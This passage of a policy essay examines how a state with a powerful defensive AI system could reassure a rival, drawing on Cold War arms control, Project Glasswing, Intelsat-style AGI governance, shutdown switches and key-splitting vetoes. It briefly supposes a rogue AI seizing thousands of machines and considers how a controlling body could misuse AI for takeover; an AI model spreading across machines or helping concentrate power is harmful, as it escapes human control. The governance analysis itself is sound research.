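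Keyworth wrote to Reagan in December 1985 to suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly control the defences in space. An interagency group studied the idea, and Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported the results to Reagan in July 1986 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. The group rejected Keyworth's version because, depending on the design, Soviet officials might secretly arrange for the system to fail or learn enough about it to build countermeasures.

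Poindexter's memorandum also listed ten criteria for judging other schemes. A scheme had to be verifiable, stable in a crisis, and a credible sign that the United States was not seeking superiority. It also had to protect intelligence sources, leave alliances as strong as before, resist countermeasures and be worth its cost. Finally, it had to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, which kept even far less sensitive goods from the Soviet Union.

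These criteria conflicted, as Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, explained to Reagan in February 1987 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Carlucci)*. He described a system in which an international body would control the sensors and interceptors in space. The system would fire at every ballistic missile, whoever launched it, and ignore peaceful rockets. But Moscow would believe this only if it could check that nobody had rigged the system, which would probably require access to the computer programs. Those programs would help it work out how to get past the defence. Test launches would reveal similar information, and Soviet officials would also learn how well American satellites could detect a launch.

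### Gorbachev's reply

At Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, Reagan told Gorbachev in person that the United States would sign a treaty committing it to share the benefits of the defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon, Gorbachev said he was sorry but could not take this seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen.

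Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the president knew what the project contained. The next morning, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, Reagan again argued for sharing, saying it was in America's own interest because a technology that everyone had would threaten no one. That afternoon the summit broke down over whether testing had to stay in laboratories.

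Gorbachev's remark about milk factories pointed to a good test of the offer. Since the missile shield did not yet exist, the Soviet Union could look instead at what the United States was willing to sell it in 1986. The United States refused to export drills because they might strengthen an enemy, so it would have had to change its whole export policy before it could export its most advanced weapon.

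Georgy Korniyenko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, had raised another objection at the Geneva summit in November 1985. He pointed out that the system would take many years to develop, and asked whether the next president would think as Reagan did once the weapons existed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985) reproduces the American record, in which Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, conceded that no administration could bind its successors. To reassure the Soviets, he said that the two countries had kept observing an arms agreement when they no longer had to. Six months later Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on long-range weapons, citing Soviet violations.

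The offer also left the United States in control. Early in 1987 Reagan suggested putting the system under international supervision. Weinberger asked whether the United States would go ahead if the Soviet Union refused, or wait for its agreement, and Reagan replied, "Hell no! We would press forward." At the same meeting Secretary of State George Shultz reminded everyone that the offer was to share the benefits of SDI, not the technology, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. On that reading, the Soviet Union would have depended on a system it did not own and could not inspect.

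Moscow may not even have wanted a shield. Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would not build one and would respond to SDI differently. Reagan's plan also depended on abolishing ballistic missiles, which his own military resisted. According to Wilson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States could abolish them by 1996 only by taking more risk or spending more money.

### What would have made the offer believable

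Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share SDI. They consider the offer apparently sincere and think that acceptance would have put the United States under pressure to deliver, with its military opposed and much of the public in favour. But accepting would also have been risky for Gorbachev. Reagan told his advisers that he wanted the agreement in advance so that everyone would know the Soviets had consented to the programme. If the United States had later failed to share, Moscow would have lost its main argument against SDI and received nothing in return.

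The United States could have made the offer more believable by starting with something small. It could have licensed some oil equipment within weeks, which would have answered Gorbachev's complaint directly. In Geneva, Shultz had proposed "open laboratories", where Soviet scientists could visit American researchers and see their work. The United States could have invited the first group without waiting for a treaty.

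The order of delivery mattered more, because it could have spared Moscow from having to trust a promise about the 1990s. In Geneva, Reagan had said that neither side should deploy a defence until the other did. A treaty could have required the United States to launch each batch of interceptors only after the Soviet Union had an equal number under its own control. If a later president had stopped sharing, the American deployment would have had to stop too, and Soviet satellites could have seen whether it did.

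That schedule would have required the United States to hand over working interceptors, which Poindexter's criteria ruled out. Perhaps the two governments could not have agreed on any version of the offer in 1986. At Reykjavik, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told the Americans that their proposals required "an exceptional level of trust", but two governments that trusted each other that much would have had little need for the shield.

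### Locks and launch warnings

The United States had more success with sharing when it stood to gain from its rival using what it shared. In the early 1960s it began fitting electronic locks, or permissive action links, to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm one without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the principle in a public speech but kept the designs secret. He did so partly in the hope that Moscow would fit locks too. A lock can only stop a weapon from working, and Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could fire a nuclear weapon without permission.

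Sharing the locks themselves would have been harder. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but, according to press reports in 2007, decided against giving Pakistan its locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A rival would have the same worry about a finished defensive AI model, and might prefer a description detailed enough to build its own.

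Shared warnings have a less encouraging history. In June 2000 President Clinton and President Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work side by side and exchange data on missile and rocket launches. The centre, which might have prevented an alarm like the one over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, never opened. A temporary version had already worked over the New Year of 2000, when Russian and American officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado in case the "millennium bug" in older computers caused false warnings.

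The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued for years about taxes and liability for accidents, while relations worsened over missile defence and other issues. The legal details were enough to delay the centre indefinitely, so neither side had to reject it outright. The Colorado centre, by contrast, dealt with a danger that both sides expected on a fixed date. An AI warning centre might also work better if it were set up temporarily for one event, such as the first week in which a stabilization system runs without human approval.

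Each side would have sent processed data to the Moscow centre, to protect the secrets of its sensors. This made the exchange easier to accept, but it would also have let a government leave out a launch it wanted to hide. A rival should therefore use shared warnings to supplement its own sensors, which would show whether the sender was leaving anything out.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic shared its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, with dozens of outside organisations for defensive use, though not with any rival of the United States. It had argued that the model was too powerful to release to the public without safeguards. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to look for flaws in their own software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic's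 *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start".

About 50 partners took part at first, and within weeks they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join if they met the company's security requirements. Japan and South Korea were among the countries with access, according to Fortune (2026). But Anthropic does not officially offer its Claude models in China.

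The project probably still gave China some protection, because Chinese companies and ministries run Linux and many of the partners' products and can install the repairs. This is the first kind of sharing in the table, and China received it without an agreement.

The head start had the opposite effect. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 flaws were in software that important Chinese organisations use. A group of mostly American companies would have known of a thousand serious weaknesses in Chinese systems before the owners did. Even if the companies used that time honestly, to write repairs, a Chinese security official would have to ask whether any of the flaws had reached American intelligence first, and nothing in the project's public rules would settle the question.

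Chinese experts paid close attention to Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which collected reactions from analysts and technologists soon after the announcement, notes that China's AI researchers had long followed Anthropic's work. The Next Web reported that the Chinese government was also anxious about Mythos as a possible cyber weapon in the weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, although officials wanted a "win-win" tone for the AI talks.

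America's allies lost access in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its frontier models to anyone outside the United States. Because of how officials interpret export rules, the order also covered foreign citizens inside the country, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Fortune reported that the company responded by suspending the models for all users. Korniyenko had asked whether a promise to share would survive a change of president. This one, which affected friendly countries, lasted less than three months under the same president.

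A version of Glasswing that reassured China would need different rules. The simplest rule would be to send fixes for widely used software to everyone at the same time, with no early access for one country's banks or armed forces. Giving China details of flaws that nobody had yet fixed would be much riskier. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, and American officials suspect that China's intelligence services see the reports. Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American agencies, so both sides would be safer if the details went first to whoever could fix the flaw.

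### Chip controls and the oil-drill objection

American limits on chip exports are the modern equivalent of the limits on oil equipment. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. If Washington promised to share a stabilization system that did not yet exist, a Chinese official could reply much as Gorbachev did. Amodei, whose company built Mythos, wants to keep high-end chips out of China altogether, according to The Next Web.

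The comparison is limited because oil drills would not have helped the Soviet Union defeat a missile shield, whereas chips would help China build AI systems that could attack or overtake the American one. A sender could therefore sincerely want to protect its rival and still refuse to sell it chips. But the rival could not run a large defensive model without chips, so even if the sender gave it the weights, they might be of little use. The rival would have to rely on a service that runs in the sender's data centres and that the sender could switch off.

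Washington also distrusts the access that Chinese companies might get through a service. American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of building Kimi K3, released in July 2026, partly by distillation, which means training it on the answers of leading American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises the response of China's Commerce Ministry, which denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation was common in both countries. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and the ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures". Whoever is right, the United States is unlikely to offer China its strongest model while it sees ordinary use of its models as theft.

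A narrower service would let the rival submit a program and receive a repaired version, with no explanation and no chance to ask other questions. The rival would learn something from each repair, but far less than from open conversation with the model. The sender could license a fixed number of chips for a data centre on the rival's territory, used only to repair software, so that the rival wouldn't have to upload its code to a foreign country. Inspectors from both sides could count the chips and check the cables.

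Such a licence would be a stronger signal than another promise, because it would make a small exception to a policy the rival resents and the rival could see within months whether the chips had arrived. The rival might seize the chips to train its own models, but if the country already had two million, seizing 5,000 would add a quarter of one percent to its total.

### Sharing the wealth

Other proposals would share the benefits of AI rather than the defensive system itself. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to chips, and offer the benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support.

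Sharing wealth with a rival can reassure it by giving it something to lose. Suppose peace with a restrained sender would bring the rival benefits worth 20, which it would forfeit by attacking. With the earlier figures, it would then not attack as long as the chance of exploitation was no more than about 42%, compared with 30% without those benefits. This works only if the rival expects the payments to continue once the sender no longer needs its goodwill. A rival might doubt this, as Korniyenko did about the shield.

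The terms of the offer also matter. Amodei's plan would reward countries for accepting the coalition's lead, and Beijing could see those rewards as compensation for submitting to the domination it fears. An offer meant to reassure a rival would have to provide the benefits without requiring the rival to give up its own programme or change sides.

Civilian technology can also have military uses. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States shared nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. Sharing an AI system that designed medicines would be generous, but some of its information about viruses would also be useful for making weapons.

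### Whether sharing a defence helps the rival defeat it

Carlucci's objection, that a rival can study a shared defence and find a way round it, also applies to AI. With a copy of the weights, a rival could practise attacking the system in private until something worked. But sharing may also make an attack less likely, so the sender has to weigh that against the greater chance that an attack would succeed.

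Suppose that a preventive war would do the sender 30 units of damage, and that sharing lowers the chance of one from 30% to 10%. Sharing then prevents 6 units of damage on average. Suppose also that a major attack would do 100 units of damage if the sender had no defence, and that the defence normally lets 5% of that through. If the rival's extra knowledge doubled that share to 10%, a major attack would do another 5 units of damage, so sharing would be worthwhile even if such an attack were certain. If the knowledge let the rival defeat the defence completely, a major attack would do another 95 units, and sharing would be worthwhile only if the chance of one was below about 6%.

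How much the sender can share depends on how much of the defence relies on secrecy. Cryptographers have long tried to design ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. A repaired software flaw likewise stays fixed even if everyone knows where it was. Methods for detecting intruders rely more on secrecy, because an intruder who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it. The sender could share repairs freely and warnings promptly, while keeping most of its detection methods secret.

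Sharing repairs could also help a rival find out whether the sender is secretly keeping some flaws for its own use, which inspectors can't easily do. The rival can use its own AI to find flaws in the same software, then check how many of them the sender has already reported. Suppose the sender's system finds 80% of the flaws planted in a test. If the rival finds 200 real flaws, an honest sender should have reported about 160 of them. If the sender had reported only 80, it would probably be holding back about half of what it had found.

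This comparison would expose a large stockpile but not a small one. A sender that reported thousands of flaws and withheld the five most useful for an attack would look almost completely honest, even though those five might be enough to shut down a power grid. The rival could reduce the danger by running its most important systems on software the sender has never examined, but it would then have to find and repair that software's flaws by itself.

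## Placing the system under multinational governance

A sender that shares its stabilization system can still stop sharing it. It loses that option if it no longer controls the system alone. Under multinational governance, several states would jointly own the system, or at least jointly decide when it may act.

Multinational governance can easily reassure the sender's allies without reassuring its rival. Suppose the sender and eight allies set up a joint body in which the rival has no vote. The body's rules would protect the allies from the sender, but the rival would have no such protection from the group. Pooling money, chips and researchers would also make the group more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

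Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that the sender wants to dominate it and a 50% chance that the sender could gain a decisive advantage alone. The risk of exploitation is then 20%. If pooling with allies raises the chance of a decisive advantage to 80%, and the allies would veto an attempt at domination half the time, the risk falls to 16%. If they would veto it only a quarter of the time, the risk rises to 24%, and the joint body leaves the rival less safe than if the sender had acted alone.

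Membership would help the rival only if its vote could block the actions it fears. Whether it could depends on the voting rules, where the compute is located, and who employs the staff. A government that has lost a vote can still send soldiers into a data centre on its own territory, and engineers it employs may follow its orders.

### The plans of 1946

When the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under a single international body. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee that ordered it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group that wrote it.

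An Atomic Development Authority would run the uranium mines and own the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under its licence. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so a national one would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority's staff, recruited from many countries, would do advanced research themselves, which would make them better than ordinary inspectors at recognising a secret project.

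The report acknowledged that the Authority could not defend a plant against seizure by its host country, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs.

The United States would hand over its knowledge, plants and bombs in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and pointed out that the country would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed midway. This was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet reader could conclude that the United States would stay ahead for as long as the transition lasted.

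The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no country should be able to veto it. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

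Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Under his plan, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

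### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The order of the steps gave each government a reason to refuse the other's plan. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan would have made the United States disarm before anyone knew whether inspections worked.

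A fairer order would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Soviet cables from late 1946 show that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, added international inspection to his proposals after the Americans criticised its absence. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. They conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail.

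That seems right, but a fairer schedule could still have been a useful test. If the United States had offered to give up something valuable at each stage, a Soviet refusal would have been much better evidence of Stalin's intentions.

Baruch also spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which mattered less than he thought. Wallace and Acheson both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Council agreed. A veto over the activation of an AI system could be much more effective, because engineers can build it into the system by encrypting the model so that no government can run it without the key.

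### Euratom and Intelsat

Joint control has worked better among partners. Six countries, including France and West Germany, founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian programmes, and its inspectors can enter the sites that handle them. The treaty exempted material for defence, so it did not stop France from testing a bomb in 1960. But it let recent enemies build nuclear industries with little fear of each other's civilian programmes.

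During the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, Soviet negotiators objected that members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would be inspecting themselves. They were especially worried about West Germany. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the International Atomic Energy Agency gained the right to check Euratom's findings. An allied AI body could similarly let outsiders the rival trusts check its work, even if the rival never joins.

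Intelsat, which owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites, shows how a leading country can share control gradually. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that the United States could have built the network alone. But the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, so it set up Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

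Each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5% as new members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. To prevent deadlock, the additional share required for some of these decisions fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

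The 1964 agreement was temporary. A permanent one took effect in 1973. It capped the American share at 40% and began transferring management away from the American company that had run the system. The United States had expected this and accepted it in exchange for a fast start on favourable terms.

Two features of Intelsat may not carry over to AI. All the parties expected America's technological lead to shrink, which made it easier to believe America's promise to share power later. A country whose AI lead was growing would be in a stronger position at the second negotiation than at the first. Intelsat also left out the main rival. Washington avoided negotiating through the UN partly because it feared Moscow would cause delays, and in 1971 the Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik. Unlike that harmless satellite network, a rival stabilization system might be dangerous.

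### A single laboratory

The AI proposal closest to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy and colleagues put forward in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

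If both the sender and the rival joined, neither would have an official project of its own, but each would still have to fear that the other had a secret one. Both would depend heavily on inspections to find such projects. Their scientists would also learn everything the joint laboratory learned, so a member that left could restart its own programme with most of the knowledge it needed. And a single laboratory has to be in one country, which gives up the protection that the 1946 report saw in spreading the plants across several.

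### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model in detail, but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train a model elsewhere using more than 10²⁷ calculations.

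The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders together 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what rules it follows, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder. China could buy all of the 23% of shares on offer to later members, paying for about a quarter of the project, and still be unable to block any decision, because the founders' 67% would be just enough to outvote it.

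This design depends heavily on the founders' rule, which the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought all of the 23%, and the treaty counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or about 68% of the votes. It could then make major decisions by itself.

To guard against seizure, the project would put half of its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The model's weights would stay encrypted, and each founder would hold part of them, so that nobody could use them unless six founders agreed. These precautions are mainly aimed at the United States. A seized data centre could be far more dangerous than a seized nuclear plant, because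 Baruch's 12 months of warning might shrink to hours.

The switches could also be misused. If each of nine leaders had a 2% chance per year of using one wrongly, out of panic or under pressure, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be about 17%. Members could reduce the harm by connecting the switches only to the data centres that train new models, so that the defences keep running.

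Countries that stopped training advanced models would get limited access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It also tells American readers, in a document Chinese officials can read, that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The project would probably be a real check on American power, but Beijing would have little reason to accept having America's allies apply it.

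### Licences and cartels

An international agency could also set only the rules and leave AI development to individual countries. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country regulated its AI companies properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Governments would find this much easier to accept than a single world laboratory, because each would keep its companies and secrets. But this arrangement would reassure a rival much less, since the sender would still decide alone when to use its stabilization system.

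Vaynman and Volpe doubt that a universal treaty would work, because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would require military AI to carry visible marks, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would have a reason to comply, because those that refused could lose access to valuable markets.

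Marking systems as military or civilian addresses Jervis's question of whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. But a stabilization system might well count as military, and a rival that saw the mark would still have to guess whether the system was for defense or offense.

### National systems with several keys

The sender could also keep its own system and give other states a veto over that system's most dangerous functions. This requires much less trust than a joint laboratory, because nobody has to share research or hand over a data centre.

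Cryptography can split a secret key among several states so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to recover it. Suppose the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the edge of a sheet of graph paper, and each of seven states knows a different point elsewhere on the line. No state can learn anything about the key from its own point, since lines through that point can cross the edge at any height. Any two states can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. A more complicated curve can require four or five points instead, and the states can choose the number in advance.

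The scheme protects the key only until someone uses it. Once enough states have combined their pieces of the key, the model has to run unencrypted on chips, and whoever controls the building that houses them might make a copy. The chips would therefore have to decrypt the model internally and stop running it when permission expired. The states would also need to be fairly sure that the sender had no second system without a lock.

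### How many keys

Seven states could hold one key each: the sender and two of its allies, the rival and one of its allies, and two neutral states. The system could isolate infected machines inside the sender's territory without permission, but it would need the agreed number of keys to shut down machines in another country.

Suppose a rogue AI has taken over 1,000 machines in a country outside the group, and the number doubles every ten minutes. The sender approves a shutdown after 5 minutes, its two allies after 15 and 20, and the two neutral states after 40 and 60. The rival and its ally refuse.

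| Keys needed | Who could start an attack by abusing the system | When the shutdown begins | Machines lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Any state alone | 5 minutes | About 1,400 |
| **3** | The sender and its allies | 20 minutes | 4,000 |
| **4** | The sender's side with one neutral | 40 minutes | 16,000 |
| **5** | The sender's side with both neutrals | 60 minutes | 64,000 |
| **6** | Nobody, without the rival's side | Never | No limit |

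A threshold of four or five keys prevents both unilateral use and paralysis. Compared with three keys, four add 20 minutes and require four times as many machines, and five add 40 minutes and require 16 times as many.

The rival would prefer to require five keys, because the sender would then need both neutral states to help with an attack, not just one. If the sender had a 30% chance of bribing or bullying each neutral state into helping, it would win over at least one 51% of the time, but both only 9% of the time. The sender would prefer to require four keys, because it could then respond to a real emergency even if one neutral state were unreachable. If each had a 10% chance of being unreachable, the sender's side could gather four keys 99% of the time, but five only 81% of the time.

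One compromise, based on Intelsat's rule for breaking deadlocks, would start the threshold at five and lower it to four if a neutral state had not answered within an hour. But a sender planning an attack would then have a reason to cut that state's communications. The states could instead allow any four of them to start a shutdown and any three to halt it. The shutdown would begin after 40 minutes, and a missing state could not delay it. The rival's side could still stop an abusive shutdown if one neutral state agreed.

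The choice of neutral states may matter more than any of these numbers. Soviet delegates complained in the 1940s that the United States could always count on a majority in the proposed atomic agency. A state that rents its compute from the sender, or depends on the sender for protection, is not neutral enough to help the rival.

### Could the joint body become the danger?

A body that controlled the world's most powerful AI could become a threat to everyone, including its members. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main worries about an international project. The proposed Atomic Development Authority would have needed thousands of engineers from many countries, and it could hardly have turned against those countries' governments without the engineers' help. A body whose AI systems did most of the work would need far fewer people, so this check on it would be weaker.

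Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than a single country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. It also thinks that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 5% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least six did would be about one in a million. But leaders' intentions are not independent, and a takeover could succeed with fewer than six conspirators if one member could seize the data centres or the director could deceive the rest.

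Limiting the body's job gives better protection. The 1946 report proposed that the Authority take over only work too dangerous to leave to nations, and that it answer to a UN body that would oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. An AI body could similarly run only the stabilization system, while members keep their own police, armies and ordinary AI.

An expiry date on the governing treaty would also help. Forethought's draft treaty would require members to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A body that had become too powerful could ignore that date, so the keys that let the system act abroad should also expire unless the members renew them. Without renewal, the system would still defend its members' own networks.

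### What exists in December 2026

No international body controls an advanced AI system or can veto its use. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which others can still sign. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

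The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Its signatories promise mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company's ability to shut down its own model is a useful safety measure, but it does not help a foreign rival that cannot trigger the shutdown itself.

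Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can license or stop a model. Guterres cannot create such powers himself, and President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI days earlier.

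Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. China made its own proposal in July 2025 for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. American officials would have much the same doubts about a Chinese-led body there as Chinese officials would about a project in which Washington held 52% of the votes.

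## Combining the measures and checking whether the rival believes them

No single measure is likely to reassure a frightened rival. Patell and Guest think this is true of each of their own proposals, but they think several together might be enough. A sender that combines measures has to put them in the right order and have a way to find out whether the rival believes them.

Each measure should be in force before the capability it covers is switched on. Suppose a stabilization system is allowed to reach the outside world only through gateways that block foreign destinations. If the gateways take six months to build and inspectors need two more to check them, the sender has to start building at least eight months before it activates the system. If the sender starts on the day of activation, the rival will face a working system for eight months with no limit it can check, and may be strongly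 tempted to sabotage the system.

The timing of the announcement also matters, because a rival starts to respond when it hears about a system, possibly years before it works. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that adversaries react to what they think a missile defence might become, so even an ineffective one can lead them to build more weapons. Suppose the sender announces its system in September, the rival sets its budget in December, and the sender publishes its limits in March. By then the rival will have committed a year's money to countermeasures, and the people running them will want funding for a second year.

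Talking to the rival before acting can help. Giles and Monaghan (2014), in *European Missile Defense and Russia*, attribute Moscow's mild reaction to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty partly to the months of talks before it. In later disputes, Moscow complained that Washington consulted it only after making decisions.

### Missile defence in Europe, 2009 to 2013

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles from Iran. Russia objected strongly. On 17 September 2009 President Obama cancelled the plan and announced the European Phased Adaptive Approach, which would begin with slower interceptors and add faster ones later.

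| Phase | Planned date | Interceptor | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2011 | SM-3 IA, on ships | About 3 km per second |
| **2** | 2015 | SM-3 IB, in Romania | About 3 km per second |
| **3** | 2018 | SM-3 IIA, in Poland | 4.5 km per second |
| **4** | 2020, later 2022 | SM-3 IIB, in Poland | 5.5 km per second |

Russia cautiously welcomed the change, then objected to the last two phases. In November 2010 NATO invited Russia to cooperate. NATO's deputy head, Alexander Vershbow, described the offer in a Moscow speech, Vershbow (2012), *NATO’s vision for missile defense cooperation with Russia*. NATO and Russian officers would work together around the clock in two centres. One would combine both sides' data on missile launches by other countries, and the other would plan how to intercept those missiles, though each side would fire only its own interceptors. By the time of the speech,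 the two sides had held a joint computer exercise in Germany.

The United States also invited Russia to its tests. Russian experts could bring their own radars and measure an interceptor's speed and altitude, but would get no classified data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Invited to Size Up US Missiles* (2011). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov turned down one invitation in 2012 because Russia wanted more than a single viewing, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Won't Accept Invitation to Observe U.S. Missile Test*.

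Russia wanted control over the system or firm limits on it. It first proposed a joint system in which both sides would control launch decisions, but NATO rejected this. Russia then asked for a legally binding promise that the interceptors would not target its missiles. Collina reports in *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls* that in June 2011 a Russian deputy defence minister suggested limiting the interceptors' speed to 3.5 kilometres per second and capping their number at 100 to 300. The American plan called for more than 500 interceptors.

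The Obama administration could not have got such limits through the Senate, which had ruled out any restriction on missile defence when it approved New START. Thirty-nine Republican senators opposed even sharing warning data with Russia. Washington offered a political statement instead. Collina's *Russia Makes New Proposal on Missile Defense* cites a precedent from 1994, when the two countries promised, without a treaty, not to aim nuclear weapons at each other. Michael McFaul, Obama's adviser on Russia, said of the Russians, "They don't believe us." Russia insisted on a binding guarantee, and the dispute also held up work on the joint centres, according to Brookings' *The Missing Missile Defense Piece in Chicago*.

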